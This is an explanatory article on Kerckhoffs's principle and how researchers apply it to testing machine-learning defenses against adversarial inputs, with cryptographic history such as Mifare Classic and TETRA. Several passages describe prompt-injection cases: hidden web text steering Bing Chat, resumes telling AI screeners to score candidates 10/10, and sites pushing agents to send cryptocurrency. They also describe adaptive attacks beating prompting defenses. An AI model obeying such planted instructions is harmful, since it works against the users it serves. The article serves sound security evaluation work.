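# Kerckhoffs's principle and testing machine-learning defenses against attackers who know them

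## Adversarial inputs, defenses and what an attacker may know

Kerckhoffs's principle is the cryptographic rule that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Researchers who attack machine-learning systems have adapted it for testing, arguing that a proposed defense should be tried against an attacker who knows how it works and plans around it. Not everyone accepts this rule, and the dispute is largely about what these attacks look like and what an attacker could plausibly know.

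Training a machine-learning model adjusts a large set of numbers, called its weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The model's architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses those weights. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label with a confidence score, while a language model takes text and returns more text. Both can do very well on ordinary inputs and still go wrong on an adversarial input, which is one built to make the system err. Most of the literature uses the term "adversarial example", which covers both doctored images and prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards.

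### A panda and a resume

Most introductions use a picture from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by .007 on the scale that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, uses internally. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees the same panda in both versions. The figure, as reproduced in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, shows the classifier's answer changing from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

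The added pattern looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the loss go up. They kept only the sign of that gradient and moved each pixel one small step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

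Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f(x)$ the model's output, $L$ the loss, $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. To explain why such a small step does so much damage, they start with a model that just adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of .007, the shift is 700 times the average weight, although no pixel has visibly changed. Real networks are more complicated, but they argue that these networks behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over.

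Language models give attackers an easier route, because instructions and data both reach the model as text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described an attack they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or email for someone else's language-model application to read. In one demonstration, text hidden from the user on a web page steered the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open.

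Prompt injection has since appeared outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, from October 2026, reports examples from the security company Barracuda, including a resume with hidden text instructing an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. A few months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, whereas in a jailbreak, the other common attack on language models, the user tries to get past the developer's restrictions.

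### The worst case as a formula

To say how robust a model is, one has to say what counts as the worst an attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition, the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $f$ is the model, $L$ is the loss, and $x$ is an ordinary input with correct answer $y$, as before. $x'$ is an altered version of $x$. $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is the distance between them, which image researchers often measure as the largest change to any single pixel. $\epsilon$ is now the attacker's budget, the greatest distance allowed. The $\max$ gives the model's highest loss on any altered version within budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over inputs and answers drawn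 from $\mathcal{X}$, the distribution of ordinary data.

Testers can easily estimate the average from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but they usually cannot compute the maximum for a model of realistic size. Instead, they run an attack, which is a search for a bad $x'$, and take the worst input it finds. If the attack finds no bad input, that result alone does not show whether none exists within the budget or the search was not good enough to find one.

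Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker would look for one directly.

The distance $\mathcal{D}$ mostly doesn't matter for prompt injection, because the attacker can put any text into a page they own. The maximum is therefore taken over all text that could appear there. Similarly, altered malware need not resemble the original as long as it still does its damage.

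### Three kinds of defense

A defense is any change to a model or its surroundings meant to make adversarial inputs fail. One approach is to generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the model the right answer to them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Their one-step attack, with a much larger budget of .25, caused errors on 89.4% of altered digits before the extra training and 17.9% after it. Developers of language models do the same with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

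A filter, or detector, tries to recognize bad inputs before they do harm, without changing the model. Three of the ten detection schemes examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) use a second neural network to classify images as natural or adversarial. For email, Barracuda recommends watching for language that tells an assistant to override its instructions.

Defenders can also transform the input to try to disrupt the attack while keeping the content usable. They might blur an image, or strip invisible characters and hidden page elements from an email before the assistant reads it. How well this works depends on how fragile the attack is, and some attacks are robust. OpenAI shows an adversarial picture of a washer that a classifier still labeled "safe" after someone had printed it on ordinary paper and photographed it with a phone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues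 (2016) report in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, that such printed images also survived blurring and changes of contrast.

### Threat models and two measures

No defense works against every attacker, since one who can rewrite the model's weights will always succeed. A defense therefore comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge under which the defense is meant to hold. The goal might be to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares much more about malicious programs passing as harmless than about the reverse. The attacker might be able to change an image's pixels by a limited amount, or to control one email in an inbox.

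Carlini and colleagues insist on threat models partly because a claim without one is hard to test. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes does not refute that claim, though it may show that the defense is of little practical use.

Two numbers summarize most tests. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The digit classifier's robust accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%, but only against the attack it had trained on, so the higher figure overstates its robustness. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. It is the usual measure for language models, where "classified correctly" often has no clear meaning.

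Robust accuracy and attack success rate both depend on how results are counted. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images. Averaging over the attacks gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image against the attack that works best on it, which gives zero. Neither measure is worth much without the model's performance on ordinary inputs, since a filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero.

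### Weights, knowledge and adaptation

The knowledge part of a threat model causes the most confusion, because people use one phrase, "white-box", for several different things.

White-box access gives the attacker the model's architecture and weights, which allow them to compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, or has no access at all. There are also levels of access in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates language-model attackers who see the scores behind each output from those who see only the finished text. White-box access is often hard to get, but not as hard as it sounds. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies ship compressed models on smartphones, where a patient attacker may extract them.

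Attackers also differ in what they know about the defense. An oblivious attacker does not know that the defense exists. Some papers call this attacker "zero-knowledge", a term with an unrelated meaning in cryptography. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the model and the defense in full, except for any secrets the threat model expressly lets the defender keep. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who has read how a detector works but does not have the trained detector. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, sorts what an attacker can know into information about the model, the data, the training and the defense. An attacker can know a lot about one of these and little about another.

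An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. For example, to attack a classifier with a detector in front of it, the attacker writes a single objective that scores an image well only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector lets it through, then follows the gradient of that objective. In a static evaluation, the tester instead runs a fixed set of attacks made before the defense or without regard to it. Knowing about a defense is not enough to make an attack adaptive. Nasr and colleagues complain that many people who build defenses, and so know them better than anyone, still test them with stock attacks they have not adjusted at all.

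| Case | Has the model's weights? | Knows the defense? | Adapts to it? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes gradients on the base model and ignores the filter in front of it | Yes | No | No | Oblivious, despite white-box access |
| Can only send queries, but words each prompt to get past the filter | No | Yes, at least in outline | Yes | Adaptive, with black-box access |
| Has the weights and the filter's code, and runs a published attack at its default settings | Yes | Yes | No | Perfect knowledge, static evaluation |
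| Has the weights and the filter, and optimizes against both together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perfect knowledge, adaptive |

People often misread the first two rows. A paper can truthfully report that its defense withstood a white-box attack when the attacker had the base model's weights but didn't know there was a filter. An attacker with no weights can be more dangerous. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompting defenses, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search that rewrote its prompts in response to feedback, without needing gradients, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

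Usage varies even among specialists. Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" for full knowledge of the whole system, including the defense, which fits only the last two rows of the table. The US standards agency NIST has tried to standardize the field's vocabulary with a taxonomy and glossary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), but readers of older papers still have to check how they use the term.

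### Transfer attacks

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can often use a transfer attack, which builds an adversarial input on one model and uses it against another. This works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, even when their architectures and training data differ. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this between their two digit classifiers. Inputs built on the ordinary model fooled the specially trained one 19.6% of the time, and inputs built on the specially trained model fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The model the attacker uses to build the inputs is called a substitute model, and the attack works better the more closely it resembles the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* simulates an attacker who knows how a detector is built and trained but doesn't have the trained version. It splits a training set in two, gives one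 half to the defender and lets the attacker train a copy on the other half. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey that knowing the training data or the training process can make up for most of what the attacker loses by not having the model. A transfer attack is adaptive if the attacker built the defense into the substitute, and oblivious otherwise.

### Gradient masking

Some defenses make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, an effect called gradient masking. For example, if a classifier rounds its confidence to 0 or 1, a small change to one pixel almost never changes the output. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method can't use it to find the images that still fool the classifier.

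Masking can also arise by accident. Training on one-step attacks can produce a model whose gradient, close to each training image, points in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defenses, reports that models trained this way held up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, even though an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks alongside gradient-based ones, and to suspect masking whenever the attacker with less access does better.

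## Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key selects one of the scramblings the procedure allows. In one of the oldest ciphers, the sender shifts every letter along the alphabet by the same number of places, which is the key. Only 25 shifts change anything, so an enemy who knows the procedure can try them all by hand. The cipher protects a message only while the procedure stays secret. Security engineers call relying on a secret procedure "security by obscurity", and Auguste Kerckhoffs wanted armies to stop doing it.

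### The six requirements of 1883

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* appeared in a French military journal in 1883, when armies were sending orders by telegraph. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any clever trick, he argued, but a cipher that must serve a whole army's commanders indefinitely has to meet six requirements:

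1. It must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble", in the translation that Petitcolas (2023) gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry.
3. Its users must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they like.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
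5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The requirement that the system can fall into enemy hands is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the physical part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines, rather than of the key. The French army of his day used a codebook that had to stay secret, so only commanders-in-chief could safely have one. If many officers carried it, even a loyal one might lose it in battle. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

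Kerckhoffs applied the rule even to a cipher he thought might be undecipherable, the Austrian colonel Fleissner's improved version of the grille. A grille is a metal plate with holes through which the sender writes the letters of a message, turning the plate between rounds. Kerckhoffs rejected Fleissner's version for war because it absolutely required secrecy.

### "The enemy knows the system"

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the requirement into a mathematical assumption. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), a paper with its roots in a classified report of 1945, defines a secrecy system as a whole family of transformations, one for each key:

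$$E = T_i M$$

Key number $i$ selects the transformation $T_i$, which turns the message $M$ into the scrambled text $E$. Each key has a probability of being chosen. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every $T_i$ and all the probabilities, but not which $i$ the sender picked. If there is only one transformation, the enemy can reverse it, so the system has no secrecy.

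Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face. He first answered that the definition covers this case. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type can count as part of the key. Hiding the type may add little security, since three types at most triple the number of possibilities the enemy has to consider, while adding two binary digits to a key quadruples it.

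His other answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually, even if it is entirely new and the enemy could not have guessed it.

Kerckhoffs accepted that no cipher meeting his requirements could be mathematically undecipherable. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy is possible against an enemy who knows the system, but only if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Keys would then be too long for an officer to memorize, so field ciphers have to rely on being too laborious to break.

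Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists "open design" among eight principles for building secure systems. They write that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. They give three reasons: reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it, a skeptical user can check that it is good enough, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. University courses still teach the passage, and Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the whole page.

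The case for relying on the key alone therefore rests on three premises: designs leak or fall into enemy hands, a key is much easier to replace than a design, and a design that outsiders have examined deserves more trust than one they haven't seen. Two secret ciphers from recent decades provide a test of these premises.

### Designs leak: the Mifare Classic card

The Mifare Classic is a contactless chip used in transit tickets and building entry cards. Its maker, NXP, kept the cipher secret, and there was no known software version, which would have been fairly easy to take apart. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) showed that a cipher could be recovered affordably from the silicon alone, which most people had thought would cost too much.

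The conference slides *Secret Algorithms in Hardware* (Nohl, 2008) describe how the researchers dissolved the card around the chip with acetone and fuming nitric acid, or bought blank chips to skip that step. They polished the chip down layer by layer, by machine or with sandpaper, and photographed it through an ordinary optical microscope. They then worked out the logic gates and their connections from the pictures.

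This is strong evidence that a determined group can extract a design from a product on public sale, but weaker evidence about secret designs in general, since the public rarely hears about the ones that stay secret. Saltzer and Schroeder limited their claim to widely distributed systems. A cipher machine in one guarded building is harder for outsiders to examine than a chip in millions of wallets.

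Wide distribution makes a cipher's design harder to keep secret because a single lost device can expose it. Suppose a network has 10,000 radios, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reaching someone able to take it apart. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one radio reaches such a person within a year is $1 - 0.999^{10000}$, or about 99.995%.

### Replacing a key and replacing a design

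Suppose each radio in a network shares its own 128-bit key (128 random zeros and ones) with a central station. In a second version, the radios instead rely on a secret algorithm, and anyone who learns it can read the traffic. Installing a new key or a new algorithm on a radio takes half an hour in either version.

| | One radio's key leaks | The secret algorithm leaks |
|---|---|---|
| What the enemy can read | That radio's messages, including recorded ones sent under the same key | The messages of all 10,000 radios, including recorded ones |
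| What the operator must redo | Generate 128 new random bits and load them into one radio and the central station | Design, check and program a new algorithm, then install it on every radio |
| Installation time | Half an hour | 5,000 hours |

The operator of the first network should expect to replace about ten keys a year. The operator of the second will almost certainly have to rebuild everything within the year, and the new algorithm will again be inside 10,000 radios that people can lose. Old and new radios also can't communicate with each other during the changeover unless the new ones keep running the compromised algorithm.

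An enemy who has the algorithm can still try to guess the key. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible values, so a million different guesses have a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-33}$ of including the right one. Mifare Classic keys have only 48 bits. According to Nohl (2008), a $100,000 cluster of programmable chips could find one in 50 minutes by trying possible keys. At the same speed, a search through all 128-bit keys would take about $10^{20}$ years.

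The Mifare case shows that replacing keys, though easy, restores security only if the cipher is sound. Once researchers knew the cipher, they found mathematical weaknesses in it, and Nohl's slides list an attack that recovers a key in 30 seconds on a personal computer. An operator could issue new keys every day and gain almost nothing, because the weakness was in the cipher, which was built into the cards' hardware.

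The people deciding about replacing the cards also misjudged how long they had. Nohl's *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1* reports that an assessment for the Dutch government, released on February 29, 2008, expected the national ticketing system to stay secure for about two more years. On March 7, according to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, the university's researchers announced a vulnerability affecting many uses of the chip. They demonstrated an attack on their own access-control system.

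Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. He also pointed out that an enemy who works out a key from one message can immediately read every later message sent under it. This is why the example gives each radio its own key. A key shared by the whole network would still be easier to replace than a secret algorithm, but losing it would expose just as much traffic.

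A good key is random, comes from a very large set, is held by few people and is easy to change. Anything proposed as the "key" of another kind of system, including a machine-learning defense, has to meet the same standard.

### What outsiders find: TETRA

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies and operators of critical infrastructure use in more than 100 countries. The standard is public, but the standards body ETSI kept its four encryption algorithms secret for more than 25 years. ETSI showed them only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*. Three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue bought a Motorola radio online and extracted the algorithms from it.

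In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels published the first in-depth public analysis of the TETRA radio standard. They found five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) describes one as an apparently intentional backdoor. ETSI rejected that description and said that export controls determined the strength of the encryption (statement reproduced in Vumetric's *TETRA radio comms used by emergency heroes easily cracked, say experts*, 2023).

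The secrecy around TETRA's encryption kept out independent reviewers for decades but did not keep out someone with a secondhand radio. That supports the premise about outside examination, though the lesson depends on whose account of the weakness is right. If it was a mistake, reviewers could have caught it early. If ETSI is right, the designers already knew that the rules limited the encryption's strength, so they would have learned little from a review, but buyers would have learned a good deal. The buyers were in the position of Saltzer and Schroeder's skeptical user, but they had no way to check the encryption.

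An 1853 book on locks made a similar argument. Some people thought it wrong to discuss how locks fail, but its author, A. C. Hobbs, replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew. Secrecy mostly kept honest owners from finding out. A textbook chapter by Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), published by MIT OpenCourseWare, quotes Hobbs and warns that the right people have to review an open design. Members of the committee that designed WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, had to pay a substantial fee, which apparently discouraged security researchers from joining. When researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems. Publishing a design only makes a good review possible, and the design earns more trust when capable people have actually tried to break it.

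### What the principle doesn't require

Kerckhoffs's principle says that a designer should rely only on the secrecy of the key, so that a cipher stays secure even if the enemy learns everything else about it. The principle applies even when the enemy knows very little. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, partly because this made the mathematics tractable, though he granted that codebreakers often don't know which system they face.

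The principle does not require anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. Governments often keep secret the ciphers they use for classified information, and such a cipher can satisfy the principle if it would stay secure after its design leaked. Kerckhoffs went further and urged the war ministry to adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy, because officers who studied ciphers would make fewer mistakes with them. This argument for openness, like the one from outside review, goes beyond the principle itself.

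A secret design can still slow an attacker down. British codebreakers working on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, were hindered at first because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors, according to a wiki article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that some specialists, especially in the military, would keep even a sound design secret, since secrecy can make an attack more expensive and more likely to be noticed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the mistake as using obscurity as the main protection instead of one measure among several. Nohl's slides on the Mifare chip are less favorable, arguing that obscurity helps only in the short run and that the lack of peer review hurts later. Whether secrecy is worthwhile for a particular system depends on costs and incentives,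 which is why *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) treats it as a matter of economics and human behavior more than computer science.

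## How the principle entered machine-learning security

A cipher has a key, so Kerckhoffs and Shannon could say exactly what to keep secret from the enemy. Most machine-learning systems have no obvious equivalent. A spam filter, for example, consists of training data, a learning algorithm and the trained weights, and applying Kerckhoffs's principle to it requires deciding which of these to assume the attacker knows. Researchers have given different answers, often while citing the same 1883 article.

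### Filters that learn from traffic

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a program that flags unusual network traffic. It represents each piece of traffic as a point, averages a fixed number $n$ of points to get a center $c$, and flags any new point farther than a radius $r$ from $c$. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector keeps updating the average. In a poisoning attack, someone who wants to get a malicious point $A$ past the detector first sends harmless points that drag the center toward $A$.

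Kloft and Laskov take the principle to mean that a security tool must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They conclude that the attacker knows which learning algorithm is running and how it operates. Because $c$ comes from the data, they argue separately that the attacker can learn it too. An attacker who can eavesdrop on the traffic to the protected server sees almost the same data as the detector and can work out almost the same average. They therefore assume that the attacker knows the trained model exactly at every moment.

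They restrict what the attacker can do instead. The attacker can add traffic but can't change anyone else's. The best move is to put each new point $x$ on the line from $c$ to $A$, exactly $r$ away from the center, where the detector still accepts it. In the version of the detector that is easiest to analyze, the center then moves by

$$\|c' - c\| = \frac{1}{n}\,\|x - c\| = \frac{r}{n}$$

If $n$ is 1,000 and the center has to move by five radii, the attacker needs 5,000 points. Nelson and Joseph had earlier analyzed a detector that keeps every point. Its $n$ grows with each point the attacker sends, so the center moves less each time, and the same shift would take about 147,000 points. Such a detector also adjusts poorly when legitimate traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov show that a detector with limited memory can be safe too, because limits on the attacker's share of the traffic, or on the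 false alarms an attack may cause, can cap how far the center moves. The cap holds against an attacker who knows the whole system, so the detector doesn't need a key.

Other researchers had made the connection earlier. The bibliography of *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) lists a 2008 paper by Mrdovic and Perunicic on keyed intrusion detection that has Kerckhoffs's principle in its title. Designers of spam filters had met the same problem. Biggio, Corona and colleagues recall in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) that spammers who found out which words a filter blocked would write "che4p" for "cheap", and that in 2006 they began moving their text into images. When filters started reading text in images, spammers added random noise to the pictures. Spammers needed no inside information to do this,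 and Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005, as Kloft and Laskov point out, that an attacker could even use machine learning to reverse-engineer a deployed classifier.

### Five things an attacker may know

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to stop reacting to each new trick and to simulate attacks before deploying a system. Their chapter concerns support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap, but the method applies to other classifiers too. A simulation needs a definite attacker, so they list what an attacker may know, wholly or in part:

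1. the training data
2. the features, meaning the way the system turns an email or a file into numbers
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of decision rule it produces
4. the trained parameters, such as the weights
5. feedback, such as the labels that the deployed classifier gives to the attacker's own samples

In their perfect-knowledge tests, the attacker has the features, the algorithm and the trained parameters. They admit that this assumption may be too pessimistic, but it shows how badly the classifier could do under attack. They consider their limited-knowledge tests more realistic. In these, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the parameters, and trains a substitute classifier on other data. This attacker could still reliably evade the target.

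Assuming that an attacker doesn't know the algorithm, or knows only some of the features, might make a system look more secure. Biggio and colleagues warn that the defender would then be relying on "security through obscurity", that so much secrecy may not be practical, and that depending on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic failures. They prefer security by design, which still permits secrets if the designer can justify them. By their account, researchers usually assume that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features. That leaves the training data and the parameters as possible secrets.

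The list has no separate entry for a defense. A spam filter doesn't need one, because the classifier is the defense. Once researchers began adding detectors to existing image classifiers, an attacker could know about the classifier but not about the detector protecting it.

### Attackers who know the process but not the weights

The tests in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reflect this change. Carlini and Wagner tried each detector against an oblivious attacker, a perfect-knowledge attacker, and what they call a limited-knowledge attacker, who has to train a copy of the detector. They credit this arrangement to a 2013 paper by Biggio and others.

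A detector that misses an oblivious attack has failed altogether, because better-informed attackers can use the same attack. If it catches the oblivious attack, Carlini and Wagner next test it against an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The limited-knowledge test measures how much protection comes from keeping the detector's parameters secret, so they consider it interesting only when a detector stops the oblivious attacker but loses to the perfectly informed one.

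Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) named a similar attacker "translucent-box" in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. This attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm, the defense and the distribution of the training data, but not the parameters that a particular training run produced. They consider this realistic for academic work because a published paper generally describes the architecture, training, defense and exact dataset. They still regard defense against white-box attacks as the ultimate objective and want researchers to test against both kinds of attack.

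The new name was introduced partly because people were using "black-box" for several different things. Some meant an attacker who can only query the model, and some meant one who trains surrogates, which are substitute models built by the same process. Others meant an attack that doesn't specifically target the defense. Ge and colleagues think tests of that last kind have limited value and call them "a clear deviation from the Kerckhoffs's principle".

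They also considered how a translucent-box attacker would use this knowledge. In a standard test, the attacker trains one surrogate, builds an input that fools it and sends that input to the target. A more determined attacker would train many surrogates, look for an input that fools several of them at once, and send it only if it also fooled enough other surrogates held in reserve. In their experiments, inputs chosen this way transferred to the target significantly more often, so a defense can look safe only because it was tested with the simpler attack.

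The table compares these attackers. A dash means that the attacker faces a classifier with no separate defense.

| Attacker | Training data | Learning method | Trained parameters | Separate defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | Known | Known | Known | – |
| Biggio and colleagues, perfect knowledge | Not known | Known | Known | – |
| Biggio and colleagues, limited knowledge | Not known | Known | Not known | – |
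| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, limited knowledge | Has similar data | Known | Has the classifier's, if the detector is a separate model | Knows its type and training, not its parameters |
| Ge and colleagues, translucent-box | Knows the distribution | Known | Not known | Knows its design, not its parameters |

Ge and colleagues describe translucent-box testing as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, and Shannon's definition of a secrecy system partly supports them. In Shannon's definition, the enemy knows a family of transformations, and the key selects one of them. The training process resembles that family, and a particular training run selects one model. The comparison fails when the attacker has the wrong model, because an adversarial input built on the wrong weights often works on the right ones, while trying a wrong 128-bit key on a message gives a codebreaker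 essentially nothing.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies each of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles to machine learning. Under "open design", Papernot argues that hiding a model rarely makes an attack much harder. The secrecy may not last, since an insider can leak the model or someone can extract it from a device that runs it. Even an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute on the answers and use it to develop attacks that transfer to the original model. Papernot also counts gradient masking as a closed design, because it conceals information from the attacker and stops working when the attacker adapts. In privacy research, by contrast, differentially private mechanisms, which limit how much a system's output can reveal about any one person's data, come with guarantees that hold whatever the adversary knows.

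Saltzer and Schroeder had allowed for secret keys, but Papernot's two reasons apply to the whole model, so on this reading the defender should expect attackers to learn the weights as well as the design. Kloft and Laskov had also assumed that the attacker has the trained model, but they relied on a fact about network traffic that doesn't hold for every system. Ge and colleagues let the defender keep the weights secret, at least until someone finds a defense that withstands white-box attacks. By the end of the decade, researchers broadly agreed that defenders should assume the attacker knows the algorithm, but they disagreed about the weights.

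### A general rule for evaluating defenses

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advised that, as a general rule, anyone who proposes a defense should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. They credited this rule to Kerckhoffs's principle and cited Saltzer and Schroeder on open design. They applied it even in black-box threat models, because an attacker who can't see the weights may still know how the defense works. A researcher therefore can't use "black-box" as a reason to test with an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

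As an exception to the rule, a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. This information serves the same purpose as a key in cryptography.

Kerckhoffs worried about ciphers that fall into enemy hands, but Carlini and colleagues argue that even researchers with no enemy in mind need adaptive attacks. Some researchers study adversarial inputs to estimate how a self-driving car's vision might fail in the worst case, or to measure how far machines lag behind human perception. Carlini and colleagues argue that they need adaptive attacks because they also want to know the most that can go wrong. Assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the defense is then partly a way to measure how badly a system can fail, and it would be appropriate even for a system that nobody plans to attack.

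The guide also withdrew support for testing against oblivious attackers. Carlini and Wagner had included one in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak opponent. According to the guide, they regretted not making this explicit and discouraged others from citing their paper to support that threat model. Carlini and colleagues write that there is "no justification" for studying it, and that stopping an oblivious attacker is a bare minimum that does not suggest a defense will survive further attacks.

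Two years later, the supplementary material to *WaveFake* (2021), a dataset for detecting faked audio, reported that the field's standing advice was for papers on adversarial defenses to test against white-box attackers, who know the inner workings of the system and actively try to get around it. This definition of "white-box" includes trying to get around the defense, which many people would call adaptation. The passage also uses Kerckhoffs's principle to defend publishing research on detecting fakes, on the grounds that attackers will eventually adapt to any defense, which is a stronger claim than the principle itself makes.

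### How the wording drifted

*WaveFake* states the cryptographic rule that an encryption scheme should still work if the adversary knows everything except a secret passphrase. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) includes the same exception. It builds a defense for image classifiers around a secret key, and its version of the principle assumes that the attacker knows the defense and the classification algorithm "but not the key".

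Other papers omit the exception for the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* attributes to Kerckhoffs the view that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about its "design and parameters". The word "parameters" is confusing here because many people would use it for the key, which in Shannon's notation is the number $i$ that selects a transformation. In machine learning the parameters are the weights, so a reader who knows only that field could easily conclude that Kerckhoffs would have wanted the weights treated as public.

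Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, drop the principle's exception for the secret key. Their system looks for hate speech, rumors and extremist posts. It asks a language model to paraphrase each post several times, runs a classifier on every version and averages the scores. They assume that attackers know the details of the detector, because the code is often public and attackers could otherwise infer or steal it. They also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which they say requires a system to stay secure "even if all its information is public". No cipher with a key could meet that requirement, because its key must stay secret.

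The slip makes no difference for many machine-learning defenses, because they have no secret component to withhold from the attacker. It matters when a defense relies on a legitimate secret. A tester who followed the broader wording would give the attacker the key and then report that the defense had failed.

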